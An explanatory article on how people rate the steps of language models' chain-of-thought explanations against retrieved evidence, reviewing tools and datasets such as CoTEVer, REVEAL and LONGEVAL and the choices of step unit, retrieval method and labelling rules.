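# Rating the steps of an AI model's explanation against retrieved evidence

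## What evidence-grounded step rating is

Evidence-grounded step rating is a way of checking the reasoning that a language model writes. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can write out their reasoning before they answer. A person compares each step of that reasoning with documents found by a search system and gives the step a score or label. In some versions, the person also rewrites the wrong steps. Researchers use the results to train models and to test automatic systems that do the same checking.

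An *explanation* is the model's step-by-step text, which much of the literature calls a chain of thought. A *step* is one unit of it, usually a sentence or a small question with its answer. *Annotators* are the people who judge steps, and an *evidence passage* is the part of a document they read to check a step. A *Likert rating* is a judgement given as a number on a short ordered scale, commonly 1 to 5.

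### Why the answer is not enough

The easiest way to grade a model is to check only its answer, but this can miss errors in its explanation. Suppose someone asks whether California or Texas has more people, and the model writes that California has 60 million and Texas has 20 million, so California is bigger. The answer is right, but both figures are wrong. The U.S. Census Bureau puts the populations at 39.4 million and 31.7 million in July 2025. Grading only the answer would give the model full credit, and training a model on the text would teach it two false figures.

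Real models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites results from ProcessBench, a 2024 test set of worked mathematics problems. On the harder problems, many solutions with correct answers contained flawed reasoning, and the share reached 51.8% on one olympiad-level collection. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the percentage is dated, but a correct answer still does not guarantee sound reasoning.

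So someone has to read the steps. An annotator can check arithmetic by redoing the sum, but facts are harder to check. *CoTEVer* (Kim, Joo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Asked about Soylent, a meal-replacement drink, the model wrote that it "uses pea protein". This is plausible, but according to the manufacturer's text, which a web search turned up, the protein came from soy. An annotator who has never read the label can't tell from the sentence alone that it is false, because the true version differs by only one word.

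One reason Kim and colleagues give for supplying documents is that a model can write a falsehood so fluently that readers cannot easily tell it from a true statement. They take this claim from earlier work and do not test it, but it is plausible. A person who is unsure of a fact often hedges or avoids stating it, whereas GPT-3 wrote the pea-protein sentence as smoothly as everything else.

### One question through CoTEVer

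Kim and colleagues at KAIST and Yonsei University released CoTEVer, an annotation tool, in March 2023 to collect good explanations for training models. Paying people to write explanations from scratch is slow and expensive, and the writers often lack the background knowledge, so CoTEVer gives annotators a machine-written draft to check.

The paper's running example is the question "Can you see harbor seals in Washington D.C.?" It comes from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that a reader can answer only by working out unstated intermediate steps. The Allen Institute for AI distributes the set, and each entry includes a true-or-false answer and a breakdown of the question into simpler ones.

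Before annotation begins, the researcher in charge decides what kind of question to allow, such as yes-or-no questions only, and writes a few model explanations for GPT-3 to imitate. An annotator then types in a question. For the question about seals, GPT-3 produced three steps and then answered no. The first step was "You can see harbor seals in the Pacific Ocean". The second was that Washington is not in the Pacific, and the third was the conclusion that nobody can see harbor seals in Washington.

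CoTEVer splits the output into steps, runs a web search for each and shows the annotator the documents that rank highest. The annotator now has four jobs:

1. Give each step a rating of 1 to 5 stars.
2. Tick the document that served as evidence.
3. Write a better version where the explanation needs one.
4. Check the model's final answer.

The tool stores all of this in a database. In the seal example, the useful document lists harbor seals on both the east and west coasts of the United States. The Los Angeles Zoo's *Harbor Seal* page also lists an Atlantic range, from the Canadian Arctic to New York and occasionally the Carolinas. With the useful document on the screen, the annotator can mark down the first step, tick the document and write that harbor seals live on both coasts.

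Kim and colleagues describe the habitat document as contradicting the first step, but that step is true as worded, and a document that puts harbor seals on the west coast supports it. The mistake is in the third step, which treats one place where the seals live as the only one. Annotators could reasonably give the first step five stars because it is true, or two because it leaves out the half of the range that matters.

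The document doesn't settle the question either, because Washington is not on the coast. Answering yes requires another fact. According to the Chesapeake Bay Program's *Harbor seals are becoming a regular highlight of winter in the Chesapeake*, harbor seals now appear regularly in winter in the Chesapeake Bay, which the city's river flows into. The National Zoo in Washington also had two harbor seals on view in January 2014 (Washingtonian, 2014). Either fact would support a yes, depending on what the person asking meant, but neither follows from a line about the two coasts.

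### Two claims without a test

Kim and colleagues claim that the documents let annotators check a step easily. Their main intuition is that revising an explanation with documents at hand is much easier than writing one from scratch, and more likely to produce a factually correct text, because the documents supply the knowledge that the annotator lacks.

Kim and colleagues tested neither expectation, though both are reasonable. In their study, twenty annotators with a background in deep learning sorted the errors in 300 explanations into types and revised the texts in CoTEVer. All twenty had the documents. Testing the claim about checking would require a second group to judge the same steps without the documents. Testing the claim about revising would require a group that wrote explanations from scratch, and a count of the errors in both sets of texts. Because every explanation in the sample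 had led to a wrong answer, the study also could not show whether documents lead annotators to find fault with sound explanations.

The claims may still be true. The paper describes a tool, and evidence of whether the tool achieves what it is supposed to has to come from other experiments.

Kim and colleagues concede that retrieved documents do not help when every fact in an explanation is correct but the reasoning between the facts is wrong. Read strictly, their own seal example is close to such a case.

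### REVEAL

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) built their procedure around that difficulty in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. They used it to create REVEAL, a collection of explanations with human labels on every step. REVEAL is meant to test *automatic raters*, which are models that do the annotator's job.

The scheme separates two kinds of step, though some steps are both. A *factual step* introduces knowledge that needs checking against an outside source. A *logical step* draws an inference from the question or from earlier steps. Annotators rate the two in separate tasks. In the first, they read the whole explanation, decide what kind of step each one is, and judge the logic, assuming that all the stated facts are true. In the second, they ignore the logic and compare each factual step with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia. Jacovi and colleagues split the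 work because they think that judging logic and checking facts interfere with each other, and that annotators have less to keep in mind when they do one at a time.

Their own illustration is another comparison of California and Texas. The explanation gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas is bigger. In the first task that conclusion counts as correct, because it follows from the two numbers. The second task covers the false number for Texas. That number matches California's 2020 census count of 39,538,223, so it is a real figure attached to the wrong state.

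REVEAL's annotators use named labels instead of stars to record whether a passage fully supports a step, partly supports it, contradicts it, or does none of these. They also write a short justification for each choice. They do not revise anything, because Jacovi and colleagues wanted a measuring instrument and did not need corrected text.

The questions come from StrategyQA and three other existing collections, which contain questions that require two linked facts, plausible and implausible sentences about athletes, and estimation puzzles such as how much water a school uses in a week. Thirteen annotators did nearly all the labelling, and each explanation received five annotations in each of the two tasks.

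The main part of REVEAL contains 704 questions, 1,002 explanations and 3,360 steps. These are the explanations in which at least three of the five annotators agreed on the label for each step. Jacovi and colleagues put the other 224 explanations, with 847 steps, in a separate file of unclear cases, so results from the main part alone describe the easier material.

REVEAL counts an explanation as correct only if all of its steps pass, and 204 of the 1,002 explanations met this standard. Some of the failures were due to the search system rather than the models, because a factual step fails when none of the three retrieved paragraphs supports it, and the system sometimes retrieved the wrong paragraphs.

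CoTEVer used a version of GPT-3, and REVEAL used a slightly later version along with two Google models, Flan-PaLM and Flan-UL2. These models have long been superseded, so their error rates are poor evidence about the models of 2026. The two projects' procedures are still worth studying, because anyone who wants people to check a newer model's explanation has to make the same choices about what counts as a step, which documents to show and what to ask.

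### True, supported, faithful

Discussions of this kind of rating often run together three properties that can come apart.

A step is *true* if it describes the world correctly. For example, "Washington D.C. is not in the Pacific Ocean" is true regardless of which documents an annotator sees.

*Support* is a relation between a step and one passage. Jacovi and colleagues use a strict definition, under which a passage supports a step if everything in the step is correct according to that passage. The 2014 article in Washingtonian supports the step "The National Zoo in Washington has two harbor seals", but it can't be used to establish whether the zoo still has two.

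Conversely, a true step can be labelled unsupported. Jacovi and colleagues found some when they rechecked a sample of the steps their annotators had given that label. In some cases the passage was relevant but left out background knowledge the reader needed, such as that ACM stands for Association for Computing Machinery. The lack of a support label therefore doesn't show that a step is false, and a label of full support is only as reliable as the passage used to judge the step.

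An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Suppose GPT-3 had answered no to the seal question only because seals and Washington seldom occur together in its training text, and had then produced the lines about the Pacific because an explanation was required. The explanation would be unfaithful, even though both of its factual steps would be true and an annotator could find a passage to support each. Lee and Hockenmaier describe a related pattern called shortcut reasoning, in which a model guesses the answer directly from the question and writes an invalid chain of steps to go with it.

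Researchers use "faithfulness" in several ways. Lee and Hockenmaier note that it most commonly means logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is a property of the text alone. Kim and colleagues call explanations "unfaithful" when they get their facts wrong. Faithfulness can also mean that an explanation reflects the model's actual process, which rating steps against retrieved evidence cannot assess. An annotator can use a web page about harbor seals to check whether GPT-3 was right about seals, but the page contains no information about why GPT-3 answered no.

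## Dividing an explanation into steps

CoTEVer and REVEAL both ask people to rate steps, but CoTEVer treats a small question and its answer as a step, while REVEAL treats each sentence as one. Researchers who evaluate summaries have rated individual clauses. The choice of unit affects what the search system looks for, how many judgements an annotator has to make, and what a low score means.

### Questions with answers

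Kim and colleagues decide what counts as a step before the model writes anything. Explanations in free prose have no common format, which makes them harder to check, so CoTEVer gives GPT-3 examples in the Self-Ask style, where the model breaks a question into smaller ones and answers each in turn. For the question "Do all crustaceans live in the ocean?", GPT-3 wrote five question-and-answer pairs. The first question was what crustaceans are, the next three were where crabs, lobsters and shrimp live, and the last repeated the original question.

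Searching is easy because each step includes a question that can serve as the query. CoTEVer sends this question to Google unchanged. "Where do crabs live?" doesn't suggest an answer, and the search returned a passage saying that some crabs live on land. A search for the model's answer, "Crabs live in the ocean", might have favoured pages that agree with it.

The format works less well at the end of an explanation, where the model combines several claims in one answer. When GPT-3 was asked whether a single bitcoin could ever cover the cost of a Volkswagen Jetta, its last answer contained the whole argument. It said that a bitcoin costs about $6,000 and a Jetta about $18,645, that the first number is smaller, and that the answer is therefore no. An annotator can give this answer only one star rating, although the bitcoin price was out of date, the comparison of the two numbers was right, and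 the conclusion was wrong.

Annotators also rate only the questions that the model included. In the crustacean example, GPT-3 didn't generate a question about whether there are crustaceans other than crabs, lobsters and shrimp. The conclusion wouldn't follow even if all three lived only in the ocean, but this gap isn't in any single question-answer pair. Self-Ask also can't divide existing text into steps, because the model has to follow the format while writing.

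### Sentences

Splitting an explanation at sentences requires nothing of the model, and it suited the short explanations in REVEAL, which average 3.4 steps in the main part of the collection. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on the plain style of the models they used. If a model puts several facts, or a fact and an inference, into one sentence, someone first has to separate the claims. Even in REVEAL, steps occasionally combined claims. Among 40 unsupported steps that the team rechecked, one made two claims, and the retrieved evidence supported only one of them.

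A more general difficulty is that sentences depend on the ones before them. For example, "It has two harbor seals" is useless as a search query without the earlier sentence about the National Zoo. The remedy is *decontextualization*, rewriting a step so that a reader can understand it alone, here as "The National Zoo has two harbor seals". REVEAL used an existing model to do this automatically before searching Wikipedia.

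The rewriting sometimes left references unclear. In one of the 40 cases, a step referred to the basketball player Jaylen Brown only as "Brown", and the rewriting did not add his first name. The search then returned irrelevant paragraphs, and the step was labeled "unsupported" although it was true. In REVEAL's separate file of unclear cases, Jacovi and colleagues noted an unclear reference in about 25 of the 199 factual steps on which annotators had disagreed.

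A rewriting model could also insert the wrong Brown, and the annotator would then check a claim that isn't in the explanation. Showing the original sentence next to the rewritten one would let the annotator catch the error.

### Clauses

Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested a smaller unit in *LONGEVAL*. They worked with summaries, which pose a similar problem because an annotator has to check a long text full of claims against a source. Their 120 summaries were about 200 words each, some of science-fiction stories and some of biomedical papers. The sentences held too much information for a single yes-or-no judgment, so the researchers split them at conjunctions and punctuation marks, which mostly produced clauses.

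Three annotators marked each clause as consistent with the source or not, and the summary's score was the percentage of clauses marked consistent. For comparison, three annotators gave each summary one overall rating, from 1 to 100 for the stories and from 1 to 5 for the papers. The table shows how much the annotators differed, measured as the average standard deviation of their scores on a 100-point scale.

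| Summaries | One overall rating | Clauses, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with long copied phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Krishna and colleagues recommend small units based on these results. The spread narrowed, but this doesn't establish that people agree better about a clause than about a whole summary, because the scale also changed, from 5 or 100 points to yes or no. For the stories, the overall ratings also came from different annotators, who had worked on an earlier project.

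Averaging also narrows the spread by itself. Suppose a summary has 25 clauses, and annotators mark each one "consistent" at random with a probability of 80%. If a mark counts as 0 or 100, its standard deviation is 100 × √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40 points. The average of *n* independent marks has a standard deviation of 40/√*n*, which is 8 points for 25 clauses. These random scores would be about as close together as the real annotators' scores were.

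The real annotators were surely not marking at random, since their clause scores ranked the summarization systems in the same order as the overall ratings did. But the spread of the averages does not measure how often two annotators gave the same clause the same mark. That agreement matters for step rating because researchers often want the labels on individual steps. The cause of the narrower spread hardly matters to someone who only needs a stable score for a whole text.

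Krishna and colleagues also examined whether annotators could judge fewer clauses. They took random subsets of the finished annotations, a different one for each annotator, and compared the resulting scores with those from the full set. With half the clauses, the rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. Some of that correlation arises because the full set includes the same half.

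Halving the number of marks made the spread 30–40% wider. This is close to the 41% increase expected if the marks were independent, since the standard deviation of their average would be multiplied by √2. For the biomedical papers, judging 30% of the clauses or fewer gave a wider spread than one overall rating.

Judging a random half is therefore a reasonable way to save money when a text has many errors and the goal is an overall score. Krishna and colleagues warn that it may work less well on texts with very few errors. If an explanation has one false step, judging a random half of the steps would miss it half the time.

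Splitting explanations into clauses creates two further problems. Clauses depend on the surrounding text even more than sentences do, so more of them need rewriting. Splitting at conjunctions also separates the parts of an inference. GPT-3's last answer about the bitcoin begins with "since", and a splitter would turn it into two prices, a comparison and a conclusion. An annotator could check each price more easily than before, but would need all four pieces to judge whether the conclusion follows.

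### How the steps look on the screen

How the same steps are displayed may also affect how well annotators do. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues tested this with undergraduates at two American universities in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025). They analysed results from 125 students after excluding four whose response times were unusually short or long.

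Each student saw ten solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, each four to seven steps long. One solution was correct, and each of the other nine contained a different kind of planted error. The student had to say whether the solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four displays:

| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step located |
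|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Text shown one step at a time, with colour coding | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of simplified computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Graph linking the quantities | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Students did significantly better on both measures with each of the three interactive displays than with plain text. For judging solutions, the p-values after correction for multiple comparisons were 0.047 for the stepped text, 0.003 for the graph and 0.023 for the other interactive display. The three did not differ significantly from one another. Students averaged 57.9 seconds per solution with the graph and 64.7 with plain text, but no two displays differed significantly in time.

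Nine out of ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than any of the four groups. Part of the gain in the first column could therefore come from students being more suspicious. The second column is better evidence, because rejecting everything doesn't help a student find the faulty step. The paper's statistics also need a correction somewhere, because it gives the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12, for accuracy, step location and time, which is very unlikely for three different measures.

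The plain text was already divided into steps, so the experiment tested how to present the steps, not whether dividing an explanation helps. The interactive displays also put a summary of the key numbers beside the solution, so the results can't show which feature helped. The students didn't have any outside facts to look up. A better layout may well help annotators who read evidence passages too, but this study didn't test that.

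*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReasonDiag, a display for much longer texts. The system splits the text into sentences, flags suspected errors automatically and draws lines between sentences that depend on each other. Sixteen people used it on two explanations and rated its help in locating faulty steps at an average of 6.25 on a 7-point scale.

Chen and colleagues conclude that ReasonDiag helps more than reading plain text alone. Their user study shows that the participants liked the system, but it had no group that read plain text, and the results they report from it are ratings and comments, not counts of errors found.

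In 13 explanations that people had labelled sentence by sentence, the automatic flags caught an average of 80% of the faulty sentences. On average, only 31% of the flagged sentences were faulty, so someone who checked every flag would spend most of the time on sound sentences.

### When an explanation runs to a hundred sentences

Those 13 explanations came from *reasoning models*, which write a long working text before answering. The explanations contain 2,030 sentences, or about 156 each. Chen and colleagues counted 1,171 of these, about 90 per explanation, as making a checkable claim; the rest were remarks such as "Let us consider this approach". If all 90 were factual steps, REVEAL's limit of three paragraphs per step would allow up to 270 comparisons per answer.

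Using larger units is one way to reduce the work. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DeltaBench, a collection of 1,236 explanations averaging 4,418 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers split each explanation at its blank lines, and GPT-4 then grouped the pieces into an average of 16 sections, each covering one sub-task.

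Annotators recorded whether each section was useful and whether it contained an error. If they found an error, they gave the number of the first wrong step, an explanation and a correction. They did not separately label any later errors in that section. About 27% of the reasoning was redundant, but annotators had to read it to find that out.

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) say in *MM-THEBench* that labelling long explanations by hand is impractical at scale. For each of 1,340 questions about images and videos, they had a model draft a short list of the steps needed for a sound solution, and people checked and revised the drafts. The lists average 4.17 steps. A second model then compares each explanation with the list for its question.

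People now do the work once per question, however many explanations there are. But they no longer read the explanations, so only the automatic comparison could catch a false remark unrelated to the listed steps. This may be acceptable for ranking models, but it is a poor substitute for step rating when the aim is to find which of a model's statements are false.

Sometimes the full text isn't available. According to Chen and colleagues, in March 2026 OpenAI and Google released only summaries of their models' reasoning, even to developers. Anthropic gave developers the full text for Claude Opus 4, and DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed it to ordinary users as well. An annotator with only a summary can't tell whether a false step comes from the reasoning or the summarizing.

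### Whether to stop at the first error

*Beyond the First Error* (2025) observes that earlier annotation methods typically stopped at the first wrong step. Stopping there saves work and avoids having to define correctness for steps that build on a mistake. REVEAL treats the correctness of a logical step as undefined if it follows an incorrect step. For mathematics, *Beyond the First Error* proposes that a later step is also wrong if it builds on the error without correcting it or trying a new approach. The purpose is to continue labelling past the first error, so that the labels include steps where the model identifies and corrects a mistake.

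Stopping at the first error makes less sense when the steps are factual claims. When GPT-3 was asked whether a lifeboat can rescue people in the Hooke Sea, the first step of its explanation placed the sea in Antarctica, and the second called it dangerous because it is in Antarctica. Kim and colleagues say that the Hooke Sea is on Mars, so both steps are wrong. The third step, which explains what a lifeboat is, is true and easy to check, but an annotator who stopped at the first error would not have rated it.

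### Steps the model takes back

Suppose a model writes that harbor seals live only in the Pacific, then corrects itself two sentences later and adds the Atlantic. The first sentence is false, and any reliable passage about the seals' range would contradict it. Recent projects have chosen different rules for whether a sentence that the model later corrects should count against the explanation.

The strictest rule for marking errors comes from *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), a study of 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Annotators mark the earliest false statement, even if the model later corrects it. Trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but a false claim made along the way is. Annotators do not have to decide which error led to the wrong answer, a judgement that Yeadon and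 colleagues consider less reliable.

The rule was still hard to apply. In a pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if a neighbouring step counted as a match. Exploratory passages caused the most disagreement in the discussion that followed, so the team decided how to treat them.

The choice of rule can change a study's results considerably. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 solutions with a correct answer and a false step. In eight, the model had repaired the error or made it in an exploratory branch. Only two had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer.

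Other projects treat retracted errors separately. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026) distinguishes errors that persist from those the model discards by the end. In *CodeTracer* (2026), which covers AI agents that write software, annotators label an action in a successful run "trial-and-error" if the agent later reverses or replaces it. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, had annotators flag self-corrected errors along with the rest.

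Abandoned errors appear to be common. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) used language models to map which steps in a text depend on which others, and concluded that wrong steps seldom affect a reasoning model's final answer. It also looked more closely at wrong steps that no later step relied on, and found that the model had switched to another strategy in 40% of cases and explicitly corrected itself in 33%. A plain count of false steps would therefore make many explanations look worse than the arguments they end up with.

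It makes sense to record both whether the passage supports the step and whether the explanation still relies on that step at the end. The false sentence about the Pacific would keep its label, with a note that the model withdrew it. Researchers could then include it when collecting false statements but leave it out when judging the final argument. The annotator has to see the rest of the text to tell whether the explanation still relies on a step. For this reason, *AbductionBench* (2026) supplies the whole sequence of steps to the model that counts uncorrected contradictions and explicit self-corrections separately.

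## Finding and showing the evidence

Once an explanation is split into steps, a retriever has to find evidence to check each step against. CoTEVer and REVEAL search for evidence differently, and a true step can get a bad label because of how the search worked.

### Two retrieval procedures

CoTEVer sends the small question in each step to Google and takes the top ten documents. It cuts them into pieces of at most 512 tokens, the most that its ranking model can read at once. That model, Sentence-T5, turns a text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. CoTEVer then orders the pieces by the cosine similarity between the question's embedding **q** and each piece's embedding **d**:

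cos(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**d**‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Treating each list as an arrow and dividing by both arrows' lengths makes the similarity depend only on their directions. Arrows pointing the same way have a similarity of 1, while the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

A high score means that a piece is about the same thing as the question, but it may not contain the answer. This kind of search also returns the most similar pieces even when none is relevant, as Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in their paper on *ragR*, a software package for systems that answer questions from documents. A full list of documents on the annotator's screen therefore doesn't indicate that evidence exists.

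REVEAL searches a 2021 copy of Wikipedia, using the step, rewritten to stand alone, as the query. Two of the three paragraphs come from *dense retrieval*, which compares embeddings, much as CoTEVer does. The third comes from BM25, an older method that scores a paragraph by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for paragraph length. Jacovi and colleagues combined the two methods to improve the chances of finding support.

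Matching on words can retrieve irrelevant paragraphs. A screenshot of REVEAL's interface shows a question about whether Albany, Georgia will reach 100,000 people before Albany, New York. Two of the retrieved paragraphs give the Georgia city's population as 77,434. The third is about SKF-77,434, a drug studied as a possible treatment for cocaine addiction.

The annotator labels the paragraphs in turn and stops at the first one that fully supports or contradicts the step. As a result, the main part of REVEAL has 3,502 pairs of a step and a paragraph for 1,979 factual steps, or about 1.8 paragraphs per step instead of three. When the search found support, it was usually in the first paragraph.

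### Searching with the question or with the claim

A search worded like the model's claim may favour pages that agree with it. For example, GPT-3 falsely claimed that Soylent uses pea protein. The manufacturer's sentence about soy doesn't contain the word "pea", so it is less likely to rank highly in a word search for the claim. Dense retrieval depends less on exact words, but it could still rank a page about another drink made with pea protein above the manufacturer's sentence.

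Questions aren't always neutral either, because in CoTEVer the model being checked writes them. For example, GPT-3's last question about Soylent was whether it used pea. Searching with the claim instead of a question also has an advantage when the claim contains a distinctive detail, such as an exact population figure.

In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) came close to testing whether searches worded like a claim favour evidence that agrees with it. They used HerO, a fact-checking system in which a model writes an imaginary fact-checking passage and then searches for real text like it. For 500 claims, they had the model write passages that supported the claim, refuted it or gave both sides. The Jaccard similarity of the retrieved documents (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.42 between the supporting and refuting searches, and 0.56 between the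 refuting and balanced ones.

Bakke and Heggelund say about half the documents are unique to each perspective, which is too high. Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of *J* share a fraction 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of their documents. That gives 59% and 72%, so between 28% and 41% of the documents differed, which is still a large change from wording alone.

The verdicts hardly changed. Searching with supporting passages raised the share of "supported" verdicts from 28.4% to 32.4%, and the other two kinds of passage changed no category by more than 0.8 points. The shift is in the expected direction, but the experiment is inconclusive. For 94 of the claims, the model refused to write at least one of the supporting passages, so some searches looked for text resembling a refusal. Bakke and Heggelund also compared which documents the searches returned but didn't count how many took each side.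 A small language model gave the verdicts, so human readers might react differently to the same documents.

The evidence is better on people who choose their own search terms. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that people tend to search in narrow terms shaped by what they already believe, and that the results then do less to change their minds. The pattern held on Google and ChatGPT, for topics from caffeine to crime rates. Prompting people to correct for it had little effect, but search tools that returned broader results helped. If the same is true of annotators, broadening their queries should help more than warning them about narrow ones.

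Some recent systems search in several ways. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) has a model write several questions to search on Google for each claim, some specific and some broad. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) describes a competition whose organisers searched with the claims and with questions that annotators had written. They also used queries with altered names, dates and events to add some misleading material to the collection.

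Extra searches don't always help, though. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared a single search using the claim with a procedure that first plans up to three questions. A model with 9 billion parameters used the retrieved passages to judge 293 claims. The first tests used small collections in which almost any search would find the right passages. Planning questions didn't improve the results there and took about four times as many calls to the model.

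They then searched the full collections, which included 20.8 million Wikipedia passages. The accuracy of the single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and planning questions did not recover the loss. One possible reason is that, although the questions widened the pool of passages, the system always chose the ones the judge read, eight at most, by comparing them with the original claim.

### Forty unsupported steps

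REVEAL's annotators labeled 38.6% of the factual steps unsupported. Jacovi and colleagues drew 40 of the unsupported steps at random, ten from each of their four question collections, and checked whether they were true.

| Finding | Steps |
|---|---|
| The step was false | 19 |
| True, with relevant passages that needed further knowledge | 13 |
| True, with irrelevant passages | 6 |
| True, with another cause (two claims in one step, or an unclear name) | 2 |

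Of the 40 unsupported steps, 21 were true. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of true steps is wide, from about 37% to 67%. Even at the low end, anyone who read "unsupported" as "false" would be wrong about more than a third of these steps.

The count of false steps is probably too high as well. The paper prints 20 of the 40 cases and marks eight of them as false. For three of those eight, the only reason given is that the researchers could not find evidence for the step. One such step is that the average American yard is 8,000 square feet. Marking these steps as false treats missing evidence as proof of falsehood, which the analysis warns against.

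A fourth claim is true. The model gave the volume of the oceans as 1.3 × 10²¹ litres, which is about right. The researchers rejected it because the oceans hold much more than 1.3 × 10¹² litres, so they seem to have misread the exponent.

Jacovi and colleagues estimate that roughly half of the unsupported cases come from imperfect retrieval, but their own breakdown doesn't quite fit this. The search returned irrelevant passages for only six of the true steps, or seven counting the one about "Brown". For the 13 in the second row, it found passages on the right subject, but the reader had to infer the rest. One step stated that clubs from Spain's La Liga won the most Champions League titles between 1992 and 2013, and checking it requires knowing which clubs play in La Liga. A better search might find a page that states this. It is less likely to help with the step "Pacifists do not support violence,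 including stoning", because few writers would bother to state it.

Automatic judges also miss evidence they have been given. In the small collections, Pavlíček and colleagues found 34 claims that were labelled true or false but got the verdict "not enough information". For 33 of them, the judge had received all the evidence that the original annotators considered sufficient. In 15 of the 33, the model did not reach a true-or-false verdict. In the other 18 it did, but the system's automatic checks overruled it.

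One of these claims was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The system retrieved a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions, and the model correctly reasoned that this refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The automatic checks found no passage to support this verdict and changed it to "not enough information".

It would help if annotators who mark a step as unsupported also recorded whether the retrieved passages were off topic or only incomplete. Off-topic passages call for a new search, while incomplete ones call for a reader with more background knowledge.

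### Sources and dates

Jacovi and colleagues chose Wikipedia because they wanted clean, reliable evidence, but some ordinary facts are hard to find there. One of the 40 steps gave the size of a king-size bed as 76 by 80 inches. The Wikipedia search returned nothing relevant, but a Google search found the answer. CoTEVer can draw on the whole web, but it ranks documents only by similarity, so it can place an unreliable page above a reliable one.

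Poor search results can make people's judgments less accurate. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. Annotators who receive ready-made results are in a somewhat different position because they don't run the searches themselves, but they too depend on what the search engine returns. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on fact-checking by crowds, warns researchers that the search engine they give people can be biased.

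Researchers sometimes leave out good sources on purpose. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) tested models on claims that the website PolitiFact had already judged. It took the top ten results from a live web search for each claim, but excluded well-known fact-checking sites and any snippet with a word such as "debunk", so that models couldn't copy the published verdict. With these restrictions, the search found no evidence for 667 claims. The exclusion makes sense in a test of judgement, but a good fact-checking article may be the most useful source for someone correcting a model's explanation.

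CoTEVer's bitcoin example shows why dates matter. Live search found a page beginning "Bitcoin's price today is $21,282.48", which showed that GPT-3's price was outdated. But once that text is in a database, a reader can't tell which day "today" refers to unless the date is stored with it.

The question was whether a bitcoin could *ever* cover the cost of a Jetta, so the price on the page was enough to answer yes, because it was above the car's $18,645. If the price had fallen below that figure a month later, a new search would have seemed to support GPT-3's answer of no, even though a bitcoin had already been worth more than the car.

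REVEAL's fixed copy of Wikipedia avoids this instability, since every annotator checks against the same text, but the text goes out of date. Of the 199 factual steps on which REVEAL's annotators disagreed most, about 19 involved a mismatch in time frames, such as "Maradona is a soccer player" next to a passage about a former footballer. Showing a date beside each passage would help, as *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* does with its snippets, but the annotator also needs to know which date the step is about.

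REVEAL's stopping rule can hide both real conflicts between sources and apparent ones caused by mismatched dates. If the first paragraph supports the step, nobody labels the second, even if it contradicts the step. Labelling all three paragraphs for every step would have meant up to 5,937 pairs, about 70% more work. The system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested has a separate verdict for conflicting evidence, which the judge can give only if it identifies passages on both sides. That verdict would suit contested subjects, but it is probably not worth the extra reading for a simple fact such as the size of a bed.

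### How much to show

REVEAL's paragraphs average 103 words, though the longest has 582. CoTEVer's pieces can run to nearly 400 words, and there may be many of them. Short passages are easier to read but more likely to leave out the sentence that matters. A common remedy is to let the pieces overlap. In their tests of ragR, Rehman and colleagues cut documents into 1,600-character pieces that overlapped by 480 characters, so that a cut was less likely to separate related sentences.

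Highlighting also reduces the reading. The annotation instructions in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) call for at most three sentences from a document, those with the strongest evidence for or against a claim. They define supporting evidence as anything that, if true, would give more reason to believe the claim. This is much weaker than REVEAL's definition of support. A sentence about seals resting on a beach in Maryland gives some reason to believe that seals reach Washington, but doesn't establish it. An annotator who sees such a sentence highlighted might mistake it for proof.

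Models can also supply the quotes themselves. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 222 medical questions and relevant sections of four clinical guidelines. The models had to follow each claim with an exact quote. A program checked whether the quote was in the guideline, and another model judged whether the quote supported the whole claim.

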